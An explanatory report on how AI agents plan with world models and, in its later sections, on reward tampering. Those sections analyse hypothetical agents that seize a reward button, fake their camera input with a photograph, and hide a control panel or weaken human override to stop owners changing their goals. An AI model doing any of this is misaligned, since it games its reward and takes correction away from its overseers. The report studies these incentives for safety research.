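In replanning, an agent carries out the start of a plan and then plans again. Control engineers call this loop model predictive control. Replanning limits the damage from prediction errors because every new plan starts from a real observation, but it can't make up for a search that stops far short of the goal. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, tested planners on simulated robot tasks with distant goals. Planning by imagination alone succeeded in 23% of episodes. Replanning raised this to 30%, while rollouts long enough to reach the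 goal raised it to 47%. Engineers can also let a robot carry out several movements before it replans, which saves computation but means it acts on older predictions.

V-JEPA 2-AC, an agent that plans without ever having received a reward signal, learned its world model from about 62 hours of robot video with no labels marking which attempts had succeeded. In 20 trials with each object, split between two laboratories, the robot arm it controlled picked up a cup and put it in the right place 80% of the time, and a box 65% of the time. To help it, people also supplied photographs of two intermediate stages.

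### Scoring a rollout

Planners that work with rewards usually score a rollout of H steps as

J = Σ γᵏ r_k + γᴴ V(s_H), with k running from 0 to H − 1

Here r_k is the predicted reward at step k, s_H is the state where the simulation stops, and V(s_H) is the estimated value of everything afterwards. If an action's outcome is uncertain, the planner averages J over the possible outcomes.

The last term, the discounted value of the final state, often decides the choice. Suppose γ is 0.9 and H is 3. The first plan has predicted rewards of 0, 0 and 5 and ends in a state worth 10, so J = 0.81 × 5 + 0.729 × 10 = 11.34. The second has predicted rewards of 2, 2 and 2 and ends in a state worth 4, so J = 8.34. The planner picks the first plan. Without the last term, the scores would be 4.05 and 5.42, and it would pick the second.

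Designers usually set γ and H by hand, but systems differ in which of the other terms they learn. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which plays chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, which also plays video games. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which plays Minecraft.

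| System | World model | Rewards along the way | Value at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | the rules of the game, supplied | none until the game ends | learned |
| MuZero | learned | learned | learned |
| Dreamer 4 | learned | learned | learned |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | learned | none | a fixed distance to the goal, measured between learned encodings |

### Tree search

AlphaZero and MuZero store possible futures in a tree. The root is the present position, and each branch is a move that leads to another position. Both programs use Monte Carlo tree search, which grows the tree through many short simulations.

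Each simulation starts at the root and follows moves down the tree. At every position it takes the move with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c P(s, a) √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average result of earlier simulations that took move a from position s. P(s, a) is the probability that a neural network gives the move before any search. N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, N(s) is the total for all moves from that position, and c is a constant, about 1.25 in MuZero. The first term favours moves that have done well so far. The rest favours moves that the network gives a high probability but the search has rarely tried.

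When a simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the program adds that position and the network estimates its value. The program then works back up the path, updating Q and N for every move on it.

Suppose the search has tried move A eight times, with an average result of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and move B once, with a result of 0.6. The network gave A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3. The formula gives 0.79 for A and 1.16 for B, so the next simulation tries B. If it reaches a position worth 0.2, B's average falls to 0.4. The formula now gives 0.81 for A and 0.80 for B, so the search returns to A.

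When the search ends, the program plays the move it tried most often, or picks a move at random, favoring those it tried more. The count is more reliable than the average estimate, because one estimate that is too high can raise the average of a move the search has barely tried.

The program uses the learned value to avoid simulating every game to its end and the learned probabilities to avoid considering every move. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, examined 70 million. AlphaZero lost none of their 100 games, but the two programs ran on different hardware, which may also have affected the result.

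AlphaZero trained by playing against itself. Its network learned to predict the result of each game and how often the search would try each move. As the network improved, the search improved too, which gave the network better examples to learn from.

AlphaZero needs the rules to work out where a move leads, which moves are legal and when the game is over. MuZero learns a substitute for the rules. One network turns past observations into a hidden state, another takes a hidden state and a move and predicts the reward and the next hidden state, and a third predicts the value and the move probabilities. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the hidden state only to support accurate predictions of rewards, values and moves, up to five steps ahead, so it doesn't have to describe the board. MuZero still matched AlphaZero at the board games, and it set a record on a benchmark of 57 Atari video games.

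MuZero ran 800 simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari. It also played Atari well with a single simulation, which meant choosing each move directly from the network's move probabilities. By the end of training, the network had apparently learned much of what had previously required search.

### The cross-entropy method

A robot hand can move any distance in any direction, so a planner can't give every possible movement its own branch. Many robot planners instead use the cross-entropy method to search over whole sequences of actions. The planner draws a batch of sequences at random from a bell curve, simulates each one with the world model and scores it. It keeps the best few, fits a new bell curve to them, and draws the next batch from that. After a set number of rounds, it returns either the centre of the last curve or the best sequence it has found.

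Suppose a plan is a single number, the distance to push a block, and the right answer is 5 cm. The first batch might be −3, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 4. The world model predicts that 2 and 4 will leave the block closest to its target. Their mean is 3 and their standard deviation is 1, so the planner draws the next batch around 3 and might get 1.5, 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4 and 5. The best two are now 4 and 5, so the mean moves to 4.5 and the standard deviation falls to 0.5.

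Real plans contain many numbers, and the search takes many more samples. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) studied planners that draw 300 sequences in each of 30 rounds and refit the curve they sample from to the best 30 sequences, which takes 9,000 rollouts for one plan. The paper also found that extra rounds can make the plan worse in reality while its predicted score keeps improving.

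V-JEPA 2-AC draws 800 samples in each of 10 rounds, which takes 16 seconds per movement on one graphics card even when it plans only one step ahead. With a world model built from a video generator, the same method took four minutes per movement, even with a tenth as many samples. At that speed, picking up an object and putting it down would take over an hour.

A better starting guess can make the search more efficient. The planner in *DexLatentWorld* (2026) starts from actions typical of its training data. *Latent World Models with Monotone Planning Costs for Image-Goal Navigation* (2026) describes a wheeled robot that samples only movements its steering allows. The robot simulates eight steps ahead on its onboard computer and replans after every step.

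A trained policy can also make the proposals. Alrasheed and colleagues used a policy that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. When a world model chose among eight of the policy's proposals, the success rate across 16 tasks rose from 65% to 77%.

Another approach, gradient-based planning, calculates how a small change to each action would change the score, then adjusts the whole sequence to improve it. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) found in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* that, after extra training of the world model, this approach matched or beat the cross-entropy method in a tenth of the time.

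If half of the best sequences pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, averaging them produces a plan that runs straight into it. Later rounds can settle on one side, but a planner that stops early may return a plan worse than any of the sequences it averaged.

### Learning in imagination

Agents in the Dreamer family use a world model mainly during training. They train a policy on simulated futures, then follow that policy without further simulation. Murphy calls this background planning, as opposed to planning at the moment of decision.

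Dreamer 4 trains in three phases. Its world model first learns to predict video of people playing Minecraft, given their mouse and keyboard actions. The recordings total about 2,500 hours, according to Murphy. The agent then learns to copy the players' actions and to predict the rewards for a given task. In the last phase, it practises entirely inside the world model. Each rollout begins from a recorded moment. The policy picks an action, the world model generates what happens next, and the policy picks again.

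The agent labels each imagined step with a predicted reward and a value. It updates the value function by temporal-difference learning, the method in the prediction-error account of dopamine, but uses imagined rewards instead of real ones. The learning target is a weighted average of J over several horizons. The policy becomes more likely to repeat an action in the same situation if the imagined future turns out better than the value function predicted, and less likely if it turns out worse. A penalty keeps the policy from moving too far from the human play it copied.

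Hafner and colleagues report that Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft purely from recordings, without practising in the game. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Imagined rollouts cover only part of that sequence, so the value function has to estimate the rewards that come after them. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes an earlier version, which was the first to collect diamonds from scratch without human data. It learned by playing the game, which Murphy says took 17 days.

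An agent like this acts by looking up a stored response, as a model-free learner does, though it may have learned that response only from simulated experience. Correcting its world model doesn't change its behaviour until it retrains its policy, so in the emptied-arm maze it could keep turning left even if its world model already predicted an empty box.

### Futures that share their early steps

With four possible actions at each step, there are 64 different three-step sequences. Simulating each one separately takes 192 predictions. But many sequences begin with the same steps, and a tree that stores each shared step once needs only 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 predictions. What the planner learns about an early step also applies to every sequence that includes it. In chess, if the first move loses a queen, the planner has a reason to doubt every sequence that starts with that move.

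The planner still has to combine the scores of those continuations into one score for the first step. It uses the highest score at points where it will choose what happens next, and the average at points where chance decides.

Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, in *Thinker* (2023), left more of the planning to learning. Their agent typically takes 19 simulated steps before each real one and learns by trial and error which futures to explore. For each possible first action, it receives the average and highest scores among the futures it has tried. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the agent solved 94.5% of levels after 50 million frames of training, compared with 56.7% for the same learning algorithm without the world model.

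### The bridge

Different possible futures can also depend on the same hidden fact. Suppose a delivery robot has to get across a river, and the bridge is open with probability 0.6. Trying to cross the bridge gives a reward of 10 if it is open and −10 if it isn't. Taking a detour gives a reward of 4. The robot can also look at the bridge before deciding, which subtracts 1 from its reward.

| Plan | Bridge open | Bridge closed | Average |
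|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Take the detour | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Look, then cross anyway | 9 | −11 | 1 |
| Look, then take the detour anyway | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Look, then cross if open, otherwise take the detour | 9 | 3 | 6.6 |

The standard cross-entropy method would never evaluate the plan worth 6.6, because each of its candidates is a fixed list of actions and "cross if open" is a rule for choosing an action later. The best fixed list is the detour, worth 4. Adding a look to a fixed list only lowers its value by 1, because the remaining actions stay the same whatever the robot sees.

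The two ways of scoring differ in the order of averaging and choosing. A fixed plan averages over the state of the bridge first and then chooses:

J(look) = −1 + max(0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10), 4) = 3

A plan that can respond to what the robot sees chooses separately in each case and then averages:

J(look) = −1 + 0.6 × max(10, 4) + 0.4 × max(−10, 4) = 6.6

Both calculations use the same correct probabilities and payoffs, so a more accurate world model wouldn't remove the difference between their results. Looking is worthwhile only because it can change the decision. If the bridge is open with probability p, looking is worth 3 + 6p, crossing blind is worth 20p − 10, and the detour is still worth 4. Looking is best when p is between about 0.17 and 0.93. Outside that range, the robot is already sure enough to act without looking. If looking gives the right answer only 80% of the time, whether the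 bridge is open or closed, it is worth 4.76, which is still better than the detour.

Replanning doesn't solve the problem, because a robot that scores only fixed plans still sets off on the detour without checking the bridge. If the bridge happened to come into view, replanning would let the robot use what it saw, but the robot wouldn't go out of its way to look. Murphy gives a similar example in which the best fixed plan earns 20, while an agent that observes the result of its first move before choosing its second is certain to earn 30. Fixed plans probably give up little reward for a robot arm whose camera sees the whole table, but they give up more when an important fact is hidden and the agent could find it out.

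A learned value function can sometimes make up for the gap. A robot that has often looked and then chosen well will have learned that the state after looking is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6 on average. If it simulates only the look and adds that stored value, J is −1 + 7.6 = 6.6. A robot that has never looked has no stored value to add.

Simulating one more step can even make the answer worse. MuZero's world model is deterministic, so it predicts a single state after the agent looks, rather than separate states for an open and a closed bridge. If that state represents the average of the two cases, the planner compares a crossing worth 2 with a detour worth 4, and again values looking at 3.

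A Dreamer-style policy can learn the whole rule because it chooses each action based on the latest simulated observation. This works only if the hidden fact stays the same throughout a rollout. If the world model shows an open bridge but samples the bridge's state again when the robot arrives, crossing after a favourable look is still worth only 2, and the policy learns that looking is useless. The same mistake makes a planner overvalue backup plans. If two routes use this bridge, the chance that at least one is open is 0.6, but a planner that samples the bridge's state separately for each route gets 0.84.

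A planner can also search over beliefs, meaning the probabilities it gives to each hidden state. Murphy describes a program called BetaZero that does this with tree search. Each simulation draws a possible state of the world from the current belief, simulates an action and the observation that would follow, and updates the belief. In about 60% of the simulations where the robot looks at the bridge, it would see that the bridge is open, and in the rest it would see that it is closed. The tree has a branch for each result, so the search can choose to cross if the bridge is open and take the detour if it is closed. This handles the bridge correctly but makes the tree larger, because every action needs a branch for each thing the robot might see. With four actions and two possible observations after each, a three-step tree has 512 endings instead of 64.

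## What the planner is trying to maximise

The formula for scoring a rollout adds up predicted rewards, which designers can compute in more than one way. The choice makes little difference in ordinary tasks, but it matters a great deal when an agent can interfere with whatever produces its reward signal, as with the button in the maze.

### Three planners and a button

Suppose a household robot plans ten steps ahead, with no discounting. Its reward function gives 1 for each step of tidying. Its owner also has a button that overrides this function and sends a signal of 5 for each step that someone holds it down. The robot's world model correctly predicts that the robot could seize the button and hold it down for all ten steps, tidying nothing.

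A signal planner scores a possible future by the reward signals it expects to receive. For example, if tidying scores 10 and holding the reward button scores 50, it seizes the button.

A current-goal planner scores the states it predicts using the reward function it has now. It too predicts the signal of 5, but its current reward function rewards only tidying, so it gives ten steps with the button a score of 0 and tidies instead.

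A learned-value planner scores predicted states with a value function trained on past reward. The robot has tidied often, and its planner scores tidying at about 10. The robot has never held the button, so the score for holding it depends on how the value function generalises to unfamiliar situations. If holding the button resembles standing idle, the score may be close to 0. If the button looks like a remote control that the owner used just before large rewards, the score may be 30, in which case the robot will seize the button.

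| Planner | Score for tidying | Score for holding the button | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal planner | 10 | 50 | seizes the button |
| Current-goal planner | 10 | 0 | tidies |
| Learned-value planner | about 10 | depends on how its value function generalises | could be either |

All three planners predict the same events, so a more accurate world model wouldn't make them agree. It would only make a signal planner more likely to find the button.

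### Self-delusion

Seizing the button is a case of wireheading, which means raising the reward signal by interfering with its source instead of doing what the designer meant to reward. The name goes back to a 1954 experiment by Olds and Milner, in which a rat pushed a bar to send current through a wire into the reward centre of its brain. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) finds a precise analogy in the delusion box, an imaginary device that rewrites an agent's observations before they reach it, in whatever way the agent chooses.

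In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau worked out which ideal planners would use such a box. They started from AIXI, an idealised mathematical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and takes the action with the highest expected score. According to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued earlier that AIXI would find ways to control its own reward channel.

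A reward-maximising agent of this kind receives its reward as part of its observations, so it can set the box to report the maximum, 1, at every step. It doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P r̄ + (1 − P), since no world can pay more than 1. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once P exceeds

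1 / (2 − r̄)

The tidying robot gets a fifth of the highest possible signal, so r̄ is 0.2 and the threshold is about 0.56. For an agent that already gets 0.9 by honest work, the threshold is about 0.91.

Ring and Orseau's other agents have no reward signal, but two of them still delude themselves. One has the goal of receiving certain observations, which it can usually get faster from the box than by doing real work. Another scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, so it sets the box to produce something predictable. The third seeks knowledge and has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing about the world from observations it has made up. Giving an agent a goal therefore doesn't prevent self-delusion if the agent checks the goal against observations that it can fake.

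A self-deluding agent is not necessarily harmless. Ring and Orseau point out that a reward-maximising agent needs to fake only its reward and can still see everything else clearly. They then let the environment rewrite the agent's program. Once the reward is at its maximum, the agent can lose it only if the program that keeps it there is changed. In a simplified case, where the only alternative program always sets the reward to 0, the best reward-maximising agent acts exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to survive.

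These arguments apply to ideal agents that no computer could run. In *Does self-evaluation enable wireheading in language models?*, Africa and Ting formalise conditions under which controlling the reward channel is strictly better for an agent than doing the task, then test the predictions on real language models.

### Scoring the state of the world

Hibbard proposed in 2012 that an agent should compute its score from its model of the environment instead of from its observations. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, write the difference as two formulas for the value of an action a:

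Signal planner: V(a) = Σ P(s | a) P(r | s) r

Planner with a utility function: V(a) = Σ P(s | a) u(s)

Both formulas sum over the possible states s, and the signal planner's also sums over the possible reward signals r. The utility function u scores states of the world. Since r doesn't appear in the second formula, the agent gains nothing by raising it. A chess program that scores predicted signals would do best to make its sensor report a win. Faking the report wouldn't help a program that scores predicted positions, because the real position could still be lost. That program would also benefit from keeping its sensors accurate, because it needs to see the board to win.

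Someone has to write the utility function u, which is easy for chess but very hard for a goal such as making people happy. The function must also take the agent's representation of the world as its input, and if the agent is a neural network, its designers may be unable to read that representation.

Daniel Dewey had suggested a way around this in 2011. His value learner doesn't know the right utility function, so it assigns probabilities to many candidates and updates them as evidence comes in. The post *Value learners and wireheading* uses the example of a drone that delivers a sandwich. To behave sensibly, the drone must judge each action by the utility function it will have after acting. The post argues that an agent like this still can't switch to whichever function is easiest to satisfy just by altering something physical, because its probability distribution already fixes what counts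 as evidence.

Everitt and Hutter show that this safeguard depends on how the agent treats its evidence. Suppose a robot believes there is a 50% chance that its owner assigns a value of 1 to having a lamp on, and a 50% chance that the owner assigns it 0. If the robot switches on the lamp and reads an accurate reward signal, the expected value is 0.5. But if the robot takes every report at face value, also rigging the sensor to report 1 will lead it to conclude that its owner values the lit lamp at 1, so that plan scores 1. An agent that learns this way gives every plan the same score as a signal planner would.

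As a remedy, Everitt and Hutter let the agent take an action only if the rewards it then expects to see match its beliefs about utility. The robot is certain that a rigged sensor will report 1, but it thinks there is only a 50% chance that the result is worth 1, so it isn't allowed to rig the sensor. They compare this to checking a fridge for milk. Deciding to look inside shouldn't change your estimate of whether there is any, though seeing the milk should. They adapted the principle from Armstrong (2015). *Motivated Value Selection* sets out conditions under which a value learner has reason to influence which values it learns, and gives an example of an "indifferent" agent that has no such reason. Everitt and Hutter's proof covers a single action followed by a single reward, and they leave open how to choose starting beliefs that make the test reliable.

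### Tampering with the function and with its inputs

Current-goal planning is simpler than value learning. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), Everitt, Kumar and colleagues describe it as simulating the states each policy would lead to, then scoring those states by the current or initial reward function. It is easiest to build when the agent knows that function. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to propose it, in 2007, for programs that could rewrite any part of their own code.

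If Θ stands for the settings of the reward function, the two kinds of planner add up different things:

Signal planner: R(s_t; Θ_t), using the settings in force at each future time t

Current-goal planner: R(s_t; Θ_now), using the present settings throughout

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to examine an agent's incentives. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it is trying to maximise, and circles for everything else. An arrow from one shape to another means the first can affect the second. The agent can have a reason to influence something as a means to reward only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward it is trying to maximise.

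In the signal planner's diagram, one chain of arrows runs from the robot's action through the state of the room to the reward, and another runs from the action through the future settings of the reward function to the reward. Designers want the agent to use only the chain through the room. Scoring by the present settings removes the arrow from future settings to reward, because an action can't change settings that were in place before it. The diagrams can show that an incentive is absent but not that one is present, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another.

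Whether holding the button counts as "tampering" depends on how people interpret the setup. If the owner had meant button presses to be part of the task, the present reward function would give a reward of 5 for each press, and a current-goal planner would hold the button too. The standard mathematics does not distinguish the reward function from the rest of the environment.

Everitt and colleagues also distinguish changing the reward function from feeding it false information. Suppose the robot's reward function takes a camera image as input and returns 1 if the room looks tidy. The robot could tape a photograph of a tidy room over the lens, which would leave the function unchanged but mean that its input no longer matches the room.

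Current-goal planning doesn't prevent this. If actually tidying fails on one step in ten, it scores 9, while the photograph scores 10 by the robot's present reward function. The robot has some reason to leave the camera alone if it also needs the camera to find its way around. Giving the reward function a separate camera would remove that reason and so strengthen the incentive to use the photograph.

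One remedy for false inputs is to base the reward on the agent's whole history of actions and observations, so that the reward function can detect when the agent has covered a camera lens. A suitable function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task, because the function could reward the agent only for following that policy exactly. But a designer who could write that function could program the policy directly. A useful reward function has to identify success in many different histories, which is much harder.

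Another remedy, based on Hibbard's idea, is to have the reward function score the agent's beliefs about the world. A robot that itself taped up the photograph should still believe that the room is a mess. This works only if the robot's beliefs track the mess and the reward function decodes them correctly. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a belief that the world is in state 1 with 90% confidence. One world model may store it as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent switches models and the reward function isn't updated to match, the function will reward the opposite of what it rewarded before.

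Neither of these remedies stops the agent from replacing the reward function, because the old function can't penalise anything after the agent replaces it. Designers would need to combine one of them with current-goal planning or with a form of value learning.

### The incentive to preserve a goal

A drawback of current-goal planning is that it can lead a robot to stop its owner from changing its goal. Suppose the owner will switch the reward function from tidying to watering the plants after five steps, but the robot can prevent this by spending one step hiding the control panel. The robot scores both futures by its present goal, so watering adds nothing to the score. It hides the panel because it then expects nine steps of tidying and a score of 9, compared with five steps and a score of 5 if it allows the switch.

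This planner correctly predicts that it will behave differently after the switch. A different version plans as if it would keep tidying whatever happens to its reward function. Because of this false prediction, it scores allowing the switch at 10, above the 9 it gives to hiding the panel, so it cooperates and leaves the panel alone. After the switch, it scores its plans by the new function and waters the plants.

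Everitt and colleagues call these two agents TI-considering and TI-ignoring. TI stands for time-inconsistency, which here means changing course when the reward function changes. They compare the agents in a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function starts with the wrong settings and gives reward for rocks. Walking past the user corrects the settings, and the agent can also change them itself by stepping on certain tiles.

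| Agent | What it does about the reward function | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| Signal planner | changes it to pay for both | rocks and diamonds |
| TI-considering current-goal planner | avoids the user and the tiles | rocks |
| TI-ignoring current-goal planner | walks past the user and leaves the tiles alone | diamonds |
| Direct learner | goes to the user as soon as possible | diamonds |
| Counterfactual learner | predicts how the user would have set it | diamonds |

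A TI-considering agent will protect a good reward function against accidents but may also protect a bad one against correction, so the better of the two current-goal planners depends on which risk worries the owner more. Some simple learning rules may already produce one kind of agent or the other. The model-free rule at the start of this report, a form of Q-learning, updates each value as if the agent will next take the action with the highest estimated value. Everitt and colleagues suggest that this may make an agent TI-ignoring. SARSA, a similar rule, uses the action the agent actually takes next, and some versions of it may be TI-considering.

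The direct learner in the table is a value learner. It tries to maximise the reward function that the user intends, and treats anything the user does as evidence about that function. It has no reason to block a message about its goal, because it can always receive the message and then disregard it, and it may do so. In the household example, with five steps left, it will water the plants only if it assigns a probability above 0.5 to the owner wanting them watered. The designer must specify how messages relate to intentions, because the agent never observes the intended reward and so can't learn the relation from data. If the designer gets this wrong, the agent may ignore a good correction.

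The counterfactual learner avoids that difficulty. It maximises the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as going to the user and staying there. Its real actions can't change what would have happened under that policy, so it has no reason to manipulate the user. But it may ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made under the harmless policy. Both learners may also seek information in unwelcome ways, such as by interrogating the user. Everitt and colleagues suggest making a learner TI-ignoring about changes to its own learning process, so the user could still switch that process off.

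The results hold only if the reward function affects the world solely through the agent's actions. If other people can read the function, for instance, an agent might change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. The reward must also depend on the state of the world and not on later versions of the reward function. For a TI-considering agent, the reward function must also carry no information about what will happen next. Otherwise the agent might alter the function just to learn from the user's reaction. Even an agent with no reason to tamper may have a badly chosen reward function.

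Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that a capable agent with a settled goal has a reason to weaken people's power to override it, whereas an agent unsure of its goal may prefer to defer to them.

### A planner whose desires change

A learned-value planner doesn't fit neatly into this analysis, because nobody writes down what it values. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes such an agent in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. He divides it into a planner that acts on its desires and a simple process, nicknamed a demon, that edits them. He thinks the human brain works roughly like this.

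The planner starts with no desires. After each event, the editing process compares the planner's desirability rating for that event with the reward that followed. If the planner gave an event 10 points and the reward is −5, the process lowers the rating. The process has no model of the world, so it relies on crude rules, such as adjusting the desirability of whatever the planner is thinking about at that moment. In reinforcement-learning terms, the desires are the agent's learned values and reward predictions, and prediction errors drive the editing.

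The planner can't use the reward function to evaluate an imagined event. It can only use its present desires, which may not match the reward the event would produce. In the button example, the planner could know that holding the button gives a signal of 5 a step and still not want to hold it, because no reward has yet made the button desirable. Byrnes concludes that an agent like this is generally trying to achieve something, but generally not the highest possible reward signal.

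He distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, a desire for more reward when other things are equal, from a strong one, a desire for reward and nothing else. He expects at most a weak drive in most cases. The editing process will sometimes run while the planner is thinking about reward itself and make that thought more desirable. But it will do the same for food, friendship and everything else the planner is thinking about when rewards arrive, so the planner will weigh reward against them.

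Byrnes gives several reasons why the drive might be weak or absent. One is that the reward signal comes too late to get much credit, if credit goes mainly to whatever comes slightly before a prediction error. Another is that credit assignment may favour simple sensory cues over abstract ideas.

He also points out that whatever predicts a reward first tends to keep the credit, as in the blocking experiments. A child learns that candy is rewarding and much later learns that certain nerve signals accompany it. By then candy already predicts the reward, so there is no prediction error to make the nerve signals desirable.

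The tidying robot shows roughly how much this matters. Suppose it rates each step as w₁ for tidying plus w₂ times the size of the reward signal. In training, every step of tidying brought a signal of 1, so any two weights that add up to 1 predict its rewards perfectly. If the robot learned about tidying first, the weights are 1 and 0, so ten steps of tidying score 10 and ten steps with the button score 0. If it learned about both together and gave them equal credit, the weights are 0.5 and 0.5. Tidying still scores 10, but holding the button now scores 25. The robot will choose the button whenever w₂ is above 0.2, so a drive that is weak in Byrnes's sense can still determine the choice if the available signal is large enough.

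An accidental press could also make the button desirable to the robot, as it did for the model-free learner in the maze. The learned-value planner is indifferent to the button only because its training is incomplete. If training continued until the value function was correct in every situation, including those with the button, this planner would make the same choices as the signal planner.

Byrnes doubts that a robot with a reward button would necessarily try to grab the button, though he calls this "a complicated and interesting question". In a later post, *Reward button alignment*, he argues that developers could probably make a future AI desire the button if they wanted to. A button press is easy to notice and comes immediately before the reward, and this timing makes the AI more likely to come to want the press than the reward signal itself. A reader of the post objected that people addicted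 to drugs often want to stop wanting the drug, so a more capable system might stop wanting the press.

The learned-value planner can also have a reason to protect its goal. If it understands that a process is editing its desires, it can foresee that it will later pursue something else, and Byrnes expects it to sabotage the process by default. He adds that people don't always mind such changes. He wouldn't care if he stopped preferring chocolate ice cream to strawberry, but he would care very much if something in his brain gradually made him stop loving his children. An AI might come to approve of having its desires edited. Byrnes suggests that developers with good enough tools for reading its world model could find the idea of continued editing there and make that idea highly desirable to the AI.

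He also describes a variation in which the process trains separate predictions, such as how much food a plan will bring, and a simple formula combines them into a score. Hunger can then raise the weight on food and immediately change an animal's plans without new learning, much as sodium shortage changed the rats' response to the salt lever. Byrnes hopes developers could redirect an AI immediately in the same way, by changing the weights, though he has no detailed plan for which predictions to train.

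## Planning and reward-seeking in systems trained by reward

Designers gave the planners in the last two sections a world model and an evaluator. Many agents trained by reward start with neither. They begin as a neural network with random settings, or as a language model, and training adjusts the settings so that the network's actions earn more reward. Nobody specifies whether the trained network should look ahead, or what it should aim for if it does.

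### What reward does to a policy

Policy-gradient methods train the policy directly instead of storing a value for each action. The simplest is called REINFORCE, and a popular refinement is PPO (proximal policy optimisation). After the agent has acted, REINFORCE changes the network's settings θ by

θ ← θ + η (G − b) ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability the network gave to the action it took, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the change in settings that would raise that probability fastest. G is the return that followed, and b is a baseline such as the average return. The action becomes more likely in similar situations if the return was above the baseline, and less likely if it was below.

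Reward enters this formula only as a multiplier. The network never receives it unless the designers also feed it in as an input. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner used this fact to argue that trained agents do not, in general, optimise reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. By this definition, an agent could be a reward optimiser without explicitly representing reward.

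Turner expects that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning won't come to value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake. He thinks a reward function is a schedule for strengthening some computations in the network and weakening others, and that it is a mistake to read it as a statement of how good each outcome is.

Suppose a person presses a button to send reward whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. When the reward arrives, the network is probably processing the rubbish, the bin and the position of its arm. The resulting update strengthens the computations that led to the action, so the robot gets better at spotting rubbish and moving it to the bin. Reward can't strengthen a computation like "press the button, because that brings reward" if that computation never occurs. The robot may learn that the button changes its network and still have no motive to press it.

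Training selects for high reward, but Turner argues that this doesn't favour agents that want reward over agents that want something that always accompanies it. For example, if the goal is the only red object in training, agents that go to red objects also earn high reward. He also points out that evolution selected for reproduction without producing animals that care only about reproducing. High reward in training can't distinguish reward-seekers from these other agents, because both would earn the same score. The tidying robot in the previous section had the same ambiguity, since many pairs of weights predicted its rewards perfectly.

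Another objection rests on theorems that guarantee some learning algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest reward if the agent explores thoroughly. Turner answers that a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself, and that designers can keep a reward button out of reach early in training. Later, a robot that cares about tidying would foresee that pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of tidying, so it would avoid the button. His colleague Quintin Pope adds that such a robot, though it doesn't want reward, might still seize the button to stop anyone else from changing its goal.

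### The limits Turner sets

A later note restricts the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. Turner expects to reach similar conclusions about planners, with exceptions. He accepts that AIXI would probably maximise reward, but he doubts that real training leads to anything like it. He does not expect Monte Carlo tree search to optimise reward when it uses a neural network to evaluate positions. He suggests that the key factor is probably how much of an agent's computation is search at the moment of decision.

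His view of tree search fits AlphaZero better than MuZero. AlphaZero searches only for wins, while MuZero also counts the rewards it predicts along the way. If MuZero's network learned to predict correctly what a reward button does, and its search reached the button, MuZero would have the same reason to press it as the signal planner. So the amount of search matters less here than whether the search uses predictions of the reward signal.

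In 2025 Turner made a larger concession, saying he hadn't understood that pretraining a language model on text would make thoughts about reward available from the start. He had originally dismissed the idea that an agent early in training would think "if tidying leads to reward, tidy". He argued that if the room happened to be blue, it would be just as arbitrary to expect "if tidying leads to a blue wall, tidy". Reinforcement learning from human ratings may well strengthen thoughts about reward, though he regards this as a question for experiment.

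The concession affects the central step of his argument. A robot with random initial settings starts with no thoughts about a grader for reward to strengthen, but a model trained on text about exams, graders and cheating can produce such thoughts before its first reward.

### A bandit with frozen weights

The writer Gwern replied on the forum LessWrong that the thesis fails even within its stated scope. A model-free training method can produce a network that runs a different learning algorithm, which may be model-based and pursue reward. Gwern's example, credited to the neuroscientist Matthew Botvinick, is a two-armed bandit, a game in which each arm pays out or doesn't.

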